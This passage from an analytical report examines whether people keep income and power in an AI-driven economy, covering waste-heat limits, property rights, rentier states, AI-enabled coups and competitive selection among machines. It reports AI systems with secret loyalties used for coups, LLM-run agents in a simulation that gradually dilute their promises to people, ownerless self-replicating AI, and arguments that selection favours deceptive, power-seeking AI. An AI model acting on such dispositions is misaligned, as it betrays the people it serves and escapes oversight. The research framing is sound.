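Using so much energy on Earth would also warm the planet, even without greenhouse gases, because nearly all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put today's waste heat at about 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 watts from the greenhouse gases that people have added. Waste heat hardly matters yet, but it would grow with every doubling of energy use.

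Sunlight delivers 1,360 watts to each square metre that faces it directly. Averaged over the whole globe, day and night, this is a quarter as much, and the planet reflects 30 per cent of it:

absorbed sunlight = (1,360 / 4) × (1 − 0.3) = 238 watts per square metre

Over Earth's entire surface, this comes to about 121,000 terawatts. One per cent of it is 1,210 terawatts, or about 60 times what people use today. Energy use would reach that level after about six doublings.

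To get rid of the extra heat, the planet has to become warmer. The heat it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so 1 per cent more heat requires a temperature about a quarter of 1 per cent higher:

warming ≈ temperature × extra heat / 4 = 288 × 0.01 / 4 ≈ 0.7 degrees

Here 288 is the average surface temperature in kelvins, or degrees Celsius above absolute zero. Using 255 instead, the temperature at which the planet as a whole radiates into space, gives 0.6 degrees. Both figures leave out feedbacks such as melting ice and extra water vapour. Balbi and Lingam compared a similar formula with a detailed climate simulation of the United States and western Europe. The formula gave 0.36 degrees and the simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54.

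A warming of 0.7 degrees would be unwelcome on top of climate change, but people could probably live with it. After nine doublings of energy use, though, the same formula gives about 6 degrees, which Balbi and Lingam say might be enough to cause a global collapse of biodiversity. After ten, it gives nearly 12 degrees, around the level at which large parts of the world could become too hot for human beings. If energy use doubled every year, the warming would rise from 0.7 degrees to nearly 12 in about four years.

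*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) calculates when waste heat would bring Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. People would die long before that, but the paper's argument about efficiency also matters here. Better machines get more done with each unit of energy, so the economy could produce more before it reached the limit, but each unit would still become the same amount of heat.

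The calculation applies to energy that would not otherwise have warmed the planet, which includes fossil fuels, nuclear power, and power that satellites collect in space and beam down. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial* (2018) treats solar energy separately for this reason. Sunlight that falls on a dark ocean turns into heat anyway, so a dark panel floating there adds almost no heat, however people use the electricity.

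A solar panel on pale desert sand adds heat because it absorbs light that the sand would have reflected. If the sand reflects 30 per cent of the sunlight, and the panel absorbs all the sunlight and turns a fifth of it into electricity, the extra heat is one and a half times the electricity. That is more heat per unit of electricity than a nuclear plant adds, if we ignore the heat the reactor wastes on site. Better panels would add much less.

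The choice of energy source therefore matters a lot. Shulman's million watts per person would come to about 8,000 terawatts. If it all came from nuclear reactors, it would warm the planet by 4 to 5 degrees before feedbacks. If it came from efficient solar panels on dark water, the warming could be slight, but the panels would cover a large part of the oceans.

### What it would cost to leave room for people

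Shulman suggests sharing out the right to release heat, much as governments share out rights to emit carbon. If the world accepted 1 per cent more heat and divided the quota equally, each person would be entitled to about 150,000 watts. Someone who used 2,500 watts could lease the rest to machine companies. If the companies bid up the price of energy, her quota would be worth more, and she could always keep enough for herself. This answers Pueyo's objection about energy, and an equal claim on land rents would do much the same for food and housing.

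The machine economy would have to pay rent on nearly all its heat, and its use of fuel and nuclear power would have to be capped at about 60 times today's total energy use. The rent should do little damage. Shulman notes that auctioning natural resources, unlike taxing capital, hardly discourages investment, because nobody has to produce land or sunlight.

Another way to protect people is to reserve places where machines can't build. Reserving half of Earth's sunlight would halve the largest solar-powered economy the planet could support, a loss of one doubling. Reserving all the land, which is 29 per cent of the surface, would remove half a doubling, or about six months of growth if the economy doubled every year. It would also push industry onto floating platforms, which are harder to build and maintain. Protecting most of the oceans as well, so that machines could use only a tenth of the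 sunlight, would remove a little over three doublings.

Moving industry off Earth would remove most of this conflict. Shulman puts the energy and cooling capacity of the rest of the solar system at about two billion times Earth's. Computing would be the easiest to move, since chips in orbit can send back drug designs as easily as chips on the ground. Farms, houses and hospitals would have to stay where people are.

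The main burden would be getting started. Lifting a kilogram clear of Earth's gravity takes at least 17 kilowatt-hours. A solar panel that produced 100 watts per kilogram would generate that much energy in about a week, though a real rocket uses several times as much, and the rocket is expensive. Self-replication greatly reduces how much has to be launched, because a lunar factory could make most of its own parts. If the move still delayed growth by two years, and output would otherwise have doubled every year, the machine economy would be a quarter as large as it could have been, until it caught up.

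Sending goods back to Earth would warm it slightly, because anything that falls from deep space releases its energy on the way down. A tonne per person per year would add about 16 terawatts, or just over 1 per cent of the heat quota.

None of this works indefinitely if the population keeps growing. Shulman thinks that longer lives, robot nannies and better fertility treatment could eventually make the population large enough to strain even these resources, though probably not for a thousand years or more. At 1 per cent growth a year, eight billion people would become eight trillion in about 700 years, and a reserve that was ample at the start would be far too small.

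Timing is a more immediate problem. Once industry has spread through the solar system, it could leave the whole Earth to people and give up less than a billionth of its energy. But while nearly all the machines are still on Earth, any land people keep is land that machine owners could have used to grow faster. People therefore most need land reserved for them when reserving it slows the machine economy most. They would have to secure it then and hope that the arrangement still held later.

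## Whether people keep their property when their work is not needed

Reserved land, shares and heat quotas are only useful while somebody enforces them. A pensioner who owns a thousandth of a robot factory relies on a company to record her holding, a court to order payment if the company refuses, and police to enforce the order. Even if every machine does exactly what its operator wants, she could lose her income if the people directing them decided to stop paying her.

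### How the landowners lost their place

Before the Industrial Revolution, a small class of aristocrats ran England's politics and owned most of its land, then the main form of capital. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the computer scientist David Duvenaud points out that the aristocrats could see what was happening and still mostly missed out on an enormous new source of wealth. Kings also lost their position, going from absolute rulers to figureheads.

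This happened largely without anyone confiscating the land. Mills and railways earned more than fields, and a mill owner could use the profits from one mill to build the next without selling shares. An aristocrat who wanted to invest in every new industry would have struggled to do so, because many of the best firms were new, small and did not need his money. Small savers today face a similar barrier to investing in private companies.

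Landlords also became worse at charging for what they owned. They knew roughly what a field would yield, so they could set a rent that took most of what the tenant had to spare. But they had little idea what the same site was worth to a mill owner, who therefore kept much of the gain. People who own the capital that AI systems use may be just as bad at estimating what those systems can earn with it. Shareholders already know far less than managers about what a company is doing, and they would know even less if software ran it.

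A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that each time the economy doubles, a fraction f of the gains on the original owners' capital leaks to newcomers, who keep all the gains on their own. If everyone reinvests everything, the original owners' share after n doublings is

(1 − f/2)^n

| Gains that leak to newcomers | Original owners' share after 10 doublings | Their wealth compared with the start |
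|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 974 times |
| 10% | 60% | 613 times |
| 50% | 6% | 58 times |

A leak of 1 per cent hardly matters, because halving the original owners' share would take 138 doublings of output, and the solar system has enough energy for fewer than fifty if energy use grows as fast as output. With a leak of 50 per cent, the original owners lose control of the economy within a few doublings but still become very rich. The English case fits this second pattern fairly well, since a minor aristocrat today has better medicine and easier travel than a powerful one had in 1750.

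The comparison is less alarming for humanity than for any particular group of owners, because the industrialists were also human. It's also unclear that newcomers would do so well again. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI able to replace human labour would make existing powers more effective and more entrenched. In *Liberalism Forever*, a defence of markets and democracy in the far future, Goldstein and Salib (2026) expect more turnover. They note that Rockefeller and Carnegie had huge early leads in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today.

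Those two may be a poor guide if software that somebody already owns takes over the work of new entrepreneurs, as Trammell and Patel expect. An ordinary saver could lose either way. Her old investments could become less important while the same few people still owned the firms that replaced them.

### Machines that belong to nobody

Gains could also go to AI systems that have no human owner. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, imagines a program that collects articles, emails them to subscribers and takes their payments. If the record of who owns it disappeared, the program would keep running as before. A tax-filing program whose owner nobody could find would pay no tax on its income, and could undercut competitors that did.

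Some people would deliberately get rid of the record of their ownership. The economist Tyler Cowen has asked why anyone would own an AI and pay taxes when they could program it to serve them and then renounce ownership. He also describes AI agents that create more agents without being told to, and suggests that nobody owns the new ones.

Fagan thinks old property rules can settle most questions about who owns an AI system. Under accession, whoever owns a thing also owns what comes from it, as the owner of a cow owns her calf. This works when someone can trace the system to its creator, or when it runs on a server that only one person uses. If it runs on a large cloud provider's machines and nobody can trace it, he prefers first possession, which would give it to the first party to decrypt it and take custody. If capturing a system would cost more than the system is worth, a government or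 charity could offer a bounty.

The legal rule of accession suits self-replicating factories well. Under this rule, a factory built by another factory would belong to the owner of the first. The new factory would be hard to hide because it needs a site and a power supply. The software and companies that direct the factory would be much easier to disown.

First possession would favor large AI companies over ordinary people, because such a company would usually be best able to find and decrypt a stray AI system. Giving these systems to a public fund would spread the gains more widely, but private searchers would then need a bounty to make the search worthwhile. Either rule is better than leaving the systems unowned, because an untaxed, ownerless business that reinvested all its income would grow faster than one that paid tax and dividends, and no person would have a claim on its wealth.

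### Institutions that stop needing people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or shop elsewhere. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that being needed gives them more influence than these deliberate acts do. Economies, states and cultures have never been able to function without people, so they have had to keep people alive, reasonably healthy and fairly cooperative. This influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

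In the United States, consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of output, and about 60 per cent of output goes to workers. Firms produce what households want because households can pay for it, and households get most of their money from wages, which firms pay because they need workers. A family without wages can influence what firms produce only by spending its dividends or government payments.

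Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers, police, officials and judges. States that wanted productive workers and motivated armies had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, which invested in education under autocratic governments and became democracies two generations later. Soldiers and clerks can also refuse orders, so a government that treats their families badly enough risks losing their cooperation. If machines fill these jobs, the government no longer faces that risk. AI systems might also draft and interpret laws too complicated for people to follow, so a citizen with a valid claim might not know she had one.

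The cultural part of the argument is more speculative. A belief or custom that ruined the people who held it used to die out with them, which limited how much harm it could do. Ideas that AI systems wrote and passed on to one another would have no such limit. AI could also supply most people's news, advice and companionship, and so affect how they vote and what they think is fair. Property rights depend on people believing that others will respect those rights, so a change in beliefs could weaken ownership before anyone changed the law.

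Taxes and public payments could replace lost wages, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that people would then depend on the government for their income. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive and cooperative. One that taxes machines and pays everybody an income has power over its citizens, while they have little economic power over it. The payments would protect people from poverty only as long as the government remained accountable, and its main reason to remain so would be weaker.

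This could happen without any official or company intending it. Each ministry might automate its own work because that was cheaper and faster, and each decision might look sensible. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They suggest measuring it, for example by tracking the fraction of major company decisions made by AI systems.

*Why do we need social singularity? (2026)* criticises gradual scenarios of this kind for assuming that technology advances without interruption. If progress stalled while mines, hospitals and chip plants still needed people, those people could refuse to work. If the technology had full closure, it would not need their work, and they would lose this leverage. Partial closure would protect only a few people, because 5,000 irreplaceable chip engineers could bargain for themselves, but this would not help a retired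 bus driver.

### States that live on oil

In some countries, called rentier states, the government lives mainly on payments for a resource such as oil, so most of its money doesn't depend on productive citizens. Drago and Laine (2025), in The Intelligence Curse, argue that advanced AI would put every government in a similar position. They think powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten the organisations' hold on power. Parents might always prefer human teachers, for example, but a government that gains nothing from educated workers has less reason to pay for schools.

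Resource-rich countries have fared very differently, as three cases from The Intelligence Curse show.

| | Norway | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource income | About 30% of state revenue comes from oil | Slightly over $8,000 a person, 1995–2014 | Slightly over $8,000 a person, 1995–2014 |
| What people received | A public fund of over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 a person | Child deaths fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births, 1971–2010 | Infant deaths fell from 263 to 109 per 1,000 births, 1971–2010 |
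| Main pressure on the rulers | Elections, courts, press and civil service | Threat of revolt | Very little outside the president's circle |

Oman and Equatorial Guinea make the clearest comparison. Both were very poor in the 1970s, the same autocrat ruled each for decades afterwards, and their resource incomes per person were about the same. Yet in Equatorial Guinea the president's small entourage kept the money, and most people remained in abject poverty. The gap in deaths between the two countries may be larger than it looks, because child mortality normally includes infants as well as older children.

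The outcome therefore depended on more than the money. In Norway, the institutions that shared it out existed long before oil was discovered. The economist Steinar Holden, a former adviser to the Norwegian finance ministry, points out that the country had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with little corruption, sound courts and an active press. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic avoided this effect.

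That is encouraging for people in established democracies, who would also have their institutions before the machines arrived. But Norway's government has always needed people to work and pay taxes. If 30 per cent of its revenue comes from oil, the other 70 per cent has to come from elsewhere. Norwegians also could not live on the fund today, because spending 3 per cent of it a year would give each of them about $9,000.

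Elections could not remove Oman's rulers. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, political scientists who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. The Intelligence Curse doubts that such a threat would work against a government with advanced AI, which could detect nearly every plot and defeat an armed uprising with drones. Even today, a ruler who buys off his people can return to repression once the danger has passed.

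The comparison with oil states is also too favorable to the machine economy. Oil states still need people to run the wells, the ministries and the army. Their governments also know that the oil will run out, so they have some reason to develop other industries, as Saudi Arabia is now trying to do. A government with self-replicating factories would have neither reason to invest in its citizens.

### Ruling without soldiers or officials

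Even a dictator needs supporters to run the state and put down uprisings, and those supporters can desert him. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that robots, drones and AI officials loyal to one person would remove this check. Lethal drones could be as small as beetles, and one for every person on Earth would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar.

Selectorate theory, which political scientists use to explain government spending, helps to show why this affects people's incomes. Suppose a government has $10 billion. It can build hospitals worth $1,000 to each of 30 million citizens, or give the money to the people who keep it in power. In a democracy, it needs the support of about 15 million people. Splitting the money among them would give each only $667, so building hospitals wins more votes.

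A dictator who depends on 100,000 officers and officials could give each of them $100,000 instead of opening the hospitals. If machines replaced all but 100 commanders and engineers, he could pay each of them $1 million and keep the remaining $9.9 billion.

Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason for the theory to stop working in the far future, because elected leaders will still need large numbers of votes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* draws on the same research but reaches a much darker conclusion. Which conclusion follows depends on whether a leader who loses an election has to leave office. Defeated leaders leave today partly because soldiers and civil servants might not obey them if they stayed. An automated army that obeyed only the president would remove that risk.

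People outside government could also seize power. A company's staff could hide instructions in the military systems they build, foreign hackers could take over those systems, or a company with fast-growing robot factories might make its own army. In *The Cognitive Revolution's What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, discusses three routes to an AI-enabled coup. AI systems might be openly loyal to one person, they might have secret loyalties, or a small group might have sole access to the most capable ones. He puts the chance of such a coup at about 10 per cent over the next 30 years. His estimate is necessarily rough because no comparable event has happened, but the risk is high enough to matter to anyone planning to live off shares.

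### Whether authoritarian states would grow faster

A country that protects its people's property might still fall under the influence of one that doesn't. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that authoritarian governments could expand their industry faster, because they can make their people consume less and are more willing to ignore environmental rules. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill consider whether an authoritarian country could win the race to build industry even if it lost the race to build advanced AI.

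Suppose the maximum growth rate is 0.6 a year. A democracy that consumes half its output grows at 0.3, and an autocracy that consumes a tenth grows at 0.54. If the autocracy starts at half the democracy's size, it catches up in about three years and is twice as large three years after that. But the democracy doesn't have to consume half its output for long. Once its output has grown severalfold, its people can live better than before on a fifth of it. The democracy would then grow at 0.48, and the autocracy would need almost twelve years to double its relative size.

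Environmental rules could make as much difference as saving. At the growth rates in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a country that burned any fuel it liked would take under three years to double in size relative to one that ran on solar panels and batteries. It would also damage the climate for everyone.

Lasting differences in growth add up even at ordinary rates. If the American economy had grown half as fast between 1950 and 2020, it would have ended up roughly the size of Germany's. And if growth keeps accelerating, a country a few years ahead widens its lead even if it saves no more than its rivals.

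Trade weakens this argument. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* raises the objection that countries that trade a lot grow together, so growth should be compared between trading blocs rather than between single countries. A group of democracies that shared machines, minerals and designs could then make up for some of what its members consumed.

*Algorithmic A-Legality (2025)* argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. They would depend on unpredictable technology and have growing numbers of redundant, discontented citizens. Many of them also justify their rule by delivering growth, so a slump would be dangerous. But unpredictability is not a problem if the machines obey, and discontent matters only if citizens can still threaten the government. A slump would worry a ruler less if he no longer needed anyone's approval. The authoritarian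 advantage therefore seems modest, though larger in the first few years, when a democracy's consumption takes up the largest share of its output.

### What might keep ownership secure

Large owners have reasons to respect small owners' property. They hold contracts with one another, and a court that lets one company cancel a pensioner's shares might let another company cancel a large owner's. They would also gain very little by stealing from small owners. If people owned 1 per cent of all machines and the economy grew at 59 per cent a year, seizing that 1 per cent would give the other owners about as much as six days of growth.

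Machine owners may respect other people's property to avoid setting a precedent for taking their own. This protects shares better than land, which machine owners may badly want while industry is still confined to Earth. Owners could also take people's property in ways that don't put their own at risk. For example, a law could force everyone with fewer than 1,000 shares to sell them at a low price without threatening any large shareholder.

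AI could make legal rights cheaper to use. Goldstein and Salib expect it to reduce the cost of checking quality, detecting fraud, monitoring whether people keep their agreements and making binding promises. A pensioner's AI lawyer might read every company report and notice a missing dividend the same day. Davidson says in *European Center for Populism Studies' Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power* that AI could also make governments more responsive, provided that democratic institutions adapt in time.

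A good lawyer is of little use if the government ignores the court, so the more important safeguard is the design of the machines that enforce the law. Engineers could build an automated police force to refuse illegal orders, or to act only when several independent authorities agree. Such a force might protect a pensioner's property more reliably than human officers do. However, the economist Sam Hammond argues on Forethought's *ForeCast* that enforcing every existing law perfectly would amount to totalitarianism. Perfect enforcement would also remove the discretion officials now use when a law is cruel or out of date.

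The strongest historical evidence for optimism is probably the failure of Karl Marx's predictions. Marx saw real pressures towards low wages and concentrated wealth, and expected a crisis. Goldstein and Salib point out that wages are now far higher than in his day and political power is more widely spread, because markets and elected governments adapted in ways nobody could have foreseen. But factory workers in Marx's time could strike, and their countries needed them as soldiers, whereas people whose work nobody needs would have to rely on rights they had already won.

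A model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson helps explain how voting rights can outlast the threat that produced them. Suppose an elite owns an economy that produces 100 units a year. In one year out of five, the poor are strong enough to take it over, but the fighting would permanently reduce its output to 40 units a year. The elite could promise them 50 units a year to prevent a revolt. But the poor would expect the elite to keep this promise only in the years when a revolt was possible, which would give them an average of 10 units a year, so they would do better to revolt and take the 40. If they have the vote, they can secure 50 units every year, even when they are too weak to revolt, and both sides avoid the fighting.

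This works because taking the vote away again is difficult. It normally requires broad consent or a coup, though automated forces could make a coup much easier. Goldstein and Salib consider what would happen if the risk of revolt fell to zero, but they doubt it will, because cheap new weapons might give citizens more power to threaten the state, and AI agents with goals of their own might also want redistribution. Neither possibility is very reassuring here, since a weapon that lets any citizen threaten the government also lets any citizen threaten the neighbours, and obedient machines would not demand anything for themselves.

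People therefore have the most bargaining power before the machines are finished. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) notes that democracy has been the exception in human history and that the conditions that sustained it may not last. Some workers are already using this power. According to Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, striking American dockworkers failed to win a total ban on automated gates, cranes and lorries, but secured protection against fully automated equipment. Hollywood screenwriters won limits on the use of AI in scripts after a strike of nearly five months. Senator Josh Hawley has called for a ban on self-driving cars and lorries.

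These measures protect jobs, mostly for a limited time. A labour contract has to be renewed, and by then the employer may have cranes that need fewer workers. Voters could use the same leverage to secure things that don't depend on their jobs, such as shares that no later government can easily cancel and a rule that no single person may command the automated police or army. Such a rule would be easiest to pass while the police and army were still made up of people, who could refuse to help anyone trying to block it.

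## Whether competition favours producers that give people less

A rule that gives people a share of output affects only the producers that follow it. Suppose one robot company gives a tenth of its output to the public while a rival abroad gives nothing. The rival has more left for building factories, so it grows faster, and in time companies like it could own most of the world's factories. This tendency of producers that reinvest more to make up a growing share of production is called selection for expansion. It can happen even if nobody wants it and every machine does what its owner intends.

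### The cost of sharing

Because growth depends on reinvestment, a producer that gives people a fraction c of its output, after replacing worn-out machines, grows at g(1 − c), where g is the maximum growth rate. If it starts at the same size as a rival that gives nothing, then after t years

sharer's size / rival's size = e^(g(1 − c)t) / e^(gt) = e^(−gct)

This falls to one half when gct equals 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2:

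t = 0.693 / (g × c)

For American industry at emergency hours, g is 0.59 a year. If growth is continuous, a producer that gives 1 per cent falls to half its rival's size in about 117 years, and one that gives 10 per cent does so in about 12. If output instead rose by 59 per cent in a single step each year, the times would be about 186 and 18 years.

Faster growth shortens these times, but it also reaches its physical limits sooner. The sharer falls to half its rival's size when the rival has doubled 1/c times, or 100 times for a gift of 1 per cent. If energy use grows as fast as output, the sunlight reaching Earth is enough for about 13 more doublings, and the solar system's energy is enough for fewer than 50.

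| Share given to people | Years to fall to half the rival's size | Size compared with the rival after 13 doublings | After 50 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 117 | 91% | 71% |
| 10% | 12 | 41% | 3% |
| 50% | 2.3 | 1% | 0.000003% |

A producer that gave people 1 per cent would still be a major part of the economy when growth had to stop, but one that gave them half would be negligible. Competition is therefore a serious threat to large gifts but a rather weak one to small gifts.

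The calculation assumes that the two producers are otherwise identical, that neither attacks or taxes the other, and that the gift brings nothing in return. A small difference in efficiency could easily outweigh a small gift. For example, a producer whose maximum growth rate was 1 per cent higher, at 0.596 instead of 0.59, could give people 1 per cent and keep pace. Sharing might also help a producer grow, for instance if a government gave the best sites to companies that shared. But a rival that became only twice as large as the sharer might use its size to seize the sharer's factories.

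People do not lose anything merely because the sharer falls behind, since a producer that gives 10 per cent still grows at 0.531 a year, and its gifts become about 200 times as large in ten years. The problem arises when sites or power run short, because one producer can then expand only if another shrinks. A sharer that keeps losing sites or power to its competitors eventually disappears, and so do its gifts. Two economic models cover this situation.

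### Machines that make too many machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes a competitive market with a fixed supply of electricity. Firms use machines and electricity to make consumer goods and new machines, and every machine wears out after one period.

As an illustration, suppose that H machines with E units of electricity produce 4HE/(H + E) units of output a year. With 100 units of electricity, the possibilities include these:

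| Machines | Total output | Needed to replace machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 133 | 50 | 83 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 267 | 200 | 67 |
| 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

People do best with 100 machines. Beyond that, each extra machine adds less to output than replacing it uses up, and with 300 machines, replacing them uses up the economy's entire output.

Each firm in the model runs one machine and decides how much electricity to buy for it. The machine's software determines how many new machines it makes before it starts making consumer goods, and the machine copies that software onto each new one. In the best economy, every machine makes one replacement and one consumer good a year.

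Suppose a copying error produces software that makes 1.1 machines and 0.9 consumer goods. If machines and consumer goods sell for the same price, the firm earns as much as before and has no reason to object. But the number of machines running the faulty software grows by 10 per cent a year, while the number running the original stays the same. Software that makes still more machines would spread even faster.

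Whether the market can stop this depends on what buyers know about the machines. Ely and Szentes prove three theorems, which cover perfect knowledge, no knowledge and imperfect knowledge.

If buyers can read the software perfectly, an economy that produces as much as possible for people can be stable, because buyers refuse to pay for machines with the faulty software. In the example, a firm running one would spend 1 unit on electricity and earn only 0.9 from consumer goods, so it would switch the machine off. The faulty machines must also sell for less, because they would still spread if they fetched the full price, even if everyone could see the fault.

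If buyers know nothing about the software, the only stable outcome is the economy with no consumer goods. Faulty machines receive the same electricity and sell for the same price as good ones, so the software that makes the most machines outcompetes the rest.

The third theorem is more surprising. If buyers can monitor machines with any error at all, however small, the only stable outcome is again zero consumption. Suppose that they observe how many machines a firm has made, with an error of up to a in either direction. A good machine gives a reading between 1 − a and 1 + a, so any reading above that range exposes a faulty one. Ely and Szentes consider the harshest response, in which the market destroys all the offspring of an exposed machine. Software that makes h copies then leaves, on average, at least

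h × G(1 + a − h)

surviving copies, where G(x) is the probability that the error is below x. Good software has h = 1 and leaves exactly one. When h is slightly above 1, the number of copies rises in proportion to the excess, but the risk of exposure hardly rises, because only an error close to the maximum would expose the machine. The number of surviving copies is therefore greater than one.

For example, suppose errors can be as large as 0.1 and become steadily rarer towards that limit. Software that makes 1.05 copies is exposed 12.5 per cent of the time and leaves an average of 0.92, so it dies out. Software that makes 1.01 copies is exposed 0.5 per cent of the time and leaves an average of about 1.005, so it spreads.

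But at that rate, the faulty software takes about 140 years to double relative to the good software. If monitoring were ten times as accurate, the most successful faulty software would take about 14,000 years to double. The theorem shows where the economy ends up but not how long it takes to get there, and the time it takes matters more to people who need food in the meantime.

The proof also requires that errors become gradually rarer as they approach the limit. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, software that made 1.01 copies would be exposed 5 per cent of the time and would leave only 0.96 copies on average. An inspection method with a sharp cut-off might therefore hold back small faults that one with a gradual cut-off would miss.

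Some of the model's assumptions favour people, who own the firms and the electricity and can unplug any machine. They still end up with nothing, because no firm gains by unplugging machines it can't tell apart from the rest. However, the model assumes that nobody can rewrite the software or return to an earlier copy. In reality, a firm that had kept one clean copy could start making consumer goods again, and desperate customers would pay it a great deal. The danger is greatest if machines copy from one another for many generations and nobody keeps the original.

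### Producers that refuse to trade with selfish ones

In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) considers a population of AI agents under no human control and asks whether they could go on providing for people if they refused to deal with any agent that didn't.

In its farming game, half the farms grow barley and half grow hops, and making beer takes both. Each barley farm meets a random hops farm. They can read each other's principles, and they make beer only if both agree to trade. Each then decides how much of its beer to send to people and how much to invest in expansion. A fixed number of farms die each round, and existing farms get the new farms that replace them in proportion to what they invested. New farms inherit their parent's principles.

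Policing is harder among farms than in a human tribe. A tribe that punishes selfish members can outcompete other tribes because cooperation makes all its members stronger. But sending beer to people does not make any farm stronger, so a population of farms that enforces sharing puts itself at a disadvantage.

Farms that share and trade with everyone soon lose to selfish farms, which invest more. Sharing farms could refuse to trade with selfish ones, but a farm that shares and still trades with everyone avoids the losses that come from refusing trade, and nobody punishes it. As such farms become common, selfish ones find partners again. The farms that still enforce this rule could also refuse to trade with those that don't, but then nobody checks whether they enforce the new rule. No finite series of such rules can be stable while people still receive beer, according to Chassang's first proposition,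 but an entirely selfish population is stable.

The second proposition gives a way out, at least against small invasions. Farms can adopt a rule that refers to itself, trading only with farms that have all the same rules, including this one. Any weakening of the rules then costs a farm its partners. To see how large an invasion such a population can survive, let s be the share of beer that enforcers send to people, and u the fraction of farms that are selfish. An enforcer finds a partner with probability 1 − u and invests 1 − s of its beer. A selfish farm finds a partner with probability u and invests everything. Enforcers grow faster if

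(1 − s)(1 − u) > u, or u < (1 − s)/(2 − s)

Enforcers that share half their beer can survive until a third of farms are selfish, while those that share 1 per cent can survive until almost half are.

Even these farms eventually fail if mutations keep occurring. Chassang's third proposition covers a population of N farms in which mutations are very rare and equally likely in both directions. In the long run, the fraction of time that the population consists of enforcers is

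(1 − s)^(N − 1) / (1 + (1 − s)^(N − 1))

This is practically zero for 100 farms that share half their beer, and about 27 per cent for 100 farms that share 1 per cent. But the long run may take an extremely long time to arrive. Chassang's formula gives a chance of about one in 270 quadrillion that one selfish mutant takes over 100 enforcers that share half their beer. The proposition is more worrying where mutations are common enough for several selfish farms to appear at once.

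Enforcers do badly as a minority because they keep giving beer away and refusing most trades. Chassang therefore proposes "pragmatic" enforcers, which behave like selfish farms until they form a large majority. They must not refuse trade until they make up at least half the population, or share beer until they make up 1/(2 − s) of it, where s is now the largest fraction of their beer they ever share. If s is one half, the threshold for sharing is two thirds of the population. Above that threshold, they can share and still grow at least as fast as selfish farms.

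The fourth proposition is that a population with only pragmatic and selfish farms then spends at least half its time entirely pragmatic, again assuming that mutations in both directions are very rare. For 100 farms and the thresholds that Chassang uses in a numerical test, the formula in the proof gives a share very close to 100%. The weakness for physical humans is that sharing stops completely whenever the enforcers fall below the threshold, and people can't survive for a few years without food.

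Chassang also ran the game with a language model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, making the decisions. Each run had 100 farms and 100 rounds, and every farm started with the principle of returning at least half its beer to people. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Starting rules | Share of beer sent to people | Total sent to people | Total beer made | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share, and trade with anyone | 14% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
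| Refuse farms that don't share | 22% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Also refuse farms that don't enforce | 27% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Relax these rules when sharing is low | 33% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

The pragmatic rules did best, and a smaller open model, Qwen3-8B, produced the same ranking. Strict enforcement achieved little more than the simpler rule, because a larger share of the beer was given away but there was less beer, so the amount given was about the same. Sharing declined under every set of rules, and averaged about 6 per cent over the last 20 rounds under the first three.

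Few farms became openly selfish. After each round, the model revised every farm's principles and added practical notes, such as which seeds gave the best yield. Its revisions gradually made promises to people vaguer or conditional, or replaced them with advice about growth. Chassang compares this to a company whose charter still mentions the public while its managers focus on profit.

The simulation exaggerates the speed of the decline because, to save money, Chassang had 40 farms replaced in every round and gave each farm a one-in-four chance of having a principle overwritten. It also tests a very expensive promise. Six per cent of a large enough output could keep everyone in comfort, but the runs were too short to show whether sharing would stabilise at that level.

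The policing depends on farms following their principles and being able to read each other's. It also depends on farms meeting at random, because a selfish farm in a small minority then usually meets an enforcer and makes no beer. If selfish farms could look for each other, even a few of them would complete all their trades and outgrow the enforcers. Real companies choose their suppliers, so exclusion would probably be much less effective than it is in the game.

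Closure matters even more, because refusing to trade threatens only producers that still need something from others. Chassang acknowledges that agents can discipline each other only if production remains largely decentralised. A farm that grew both barley and hops would not need a trading partner, and neither would a network of factories with full closure.

### Breeding and natural selection

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects competition to shape the machines' character as well as how much they give away. He applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, the differences must affect how many descendants they leave, and the descendants must inherit them. AI systems meet all three, since there are many of them, some are more successful than others, and developers copy features of the successful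 ones.

Hendrycks adds that natural selection usually favours selfishness. Animals help relatives, or others that may return the favour, but very capable machines would have little reason of either kind to help people. Companies and armies would hand more and more decisions to the systems that worked best, because any company or army that held back would lose to its rivals. Hendrycks expects the winning systems to deceive, seek power and have only weak moral constraints.

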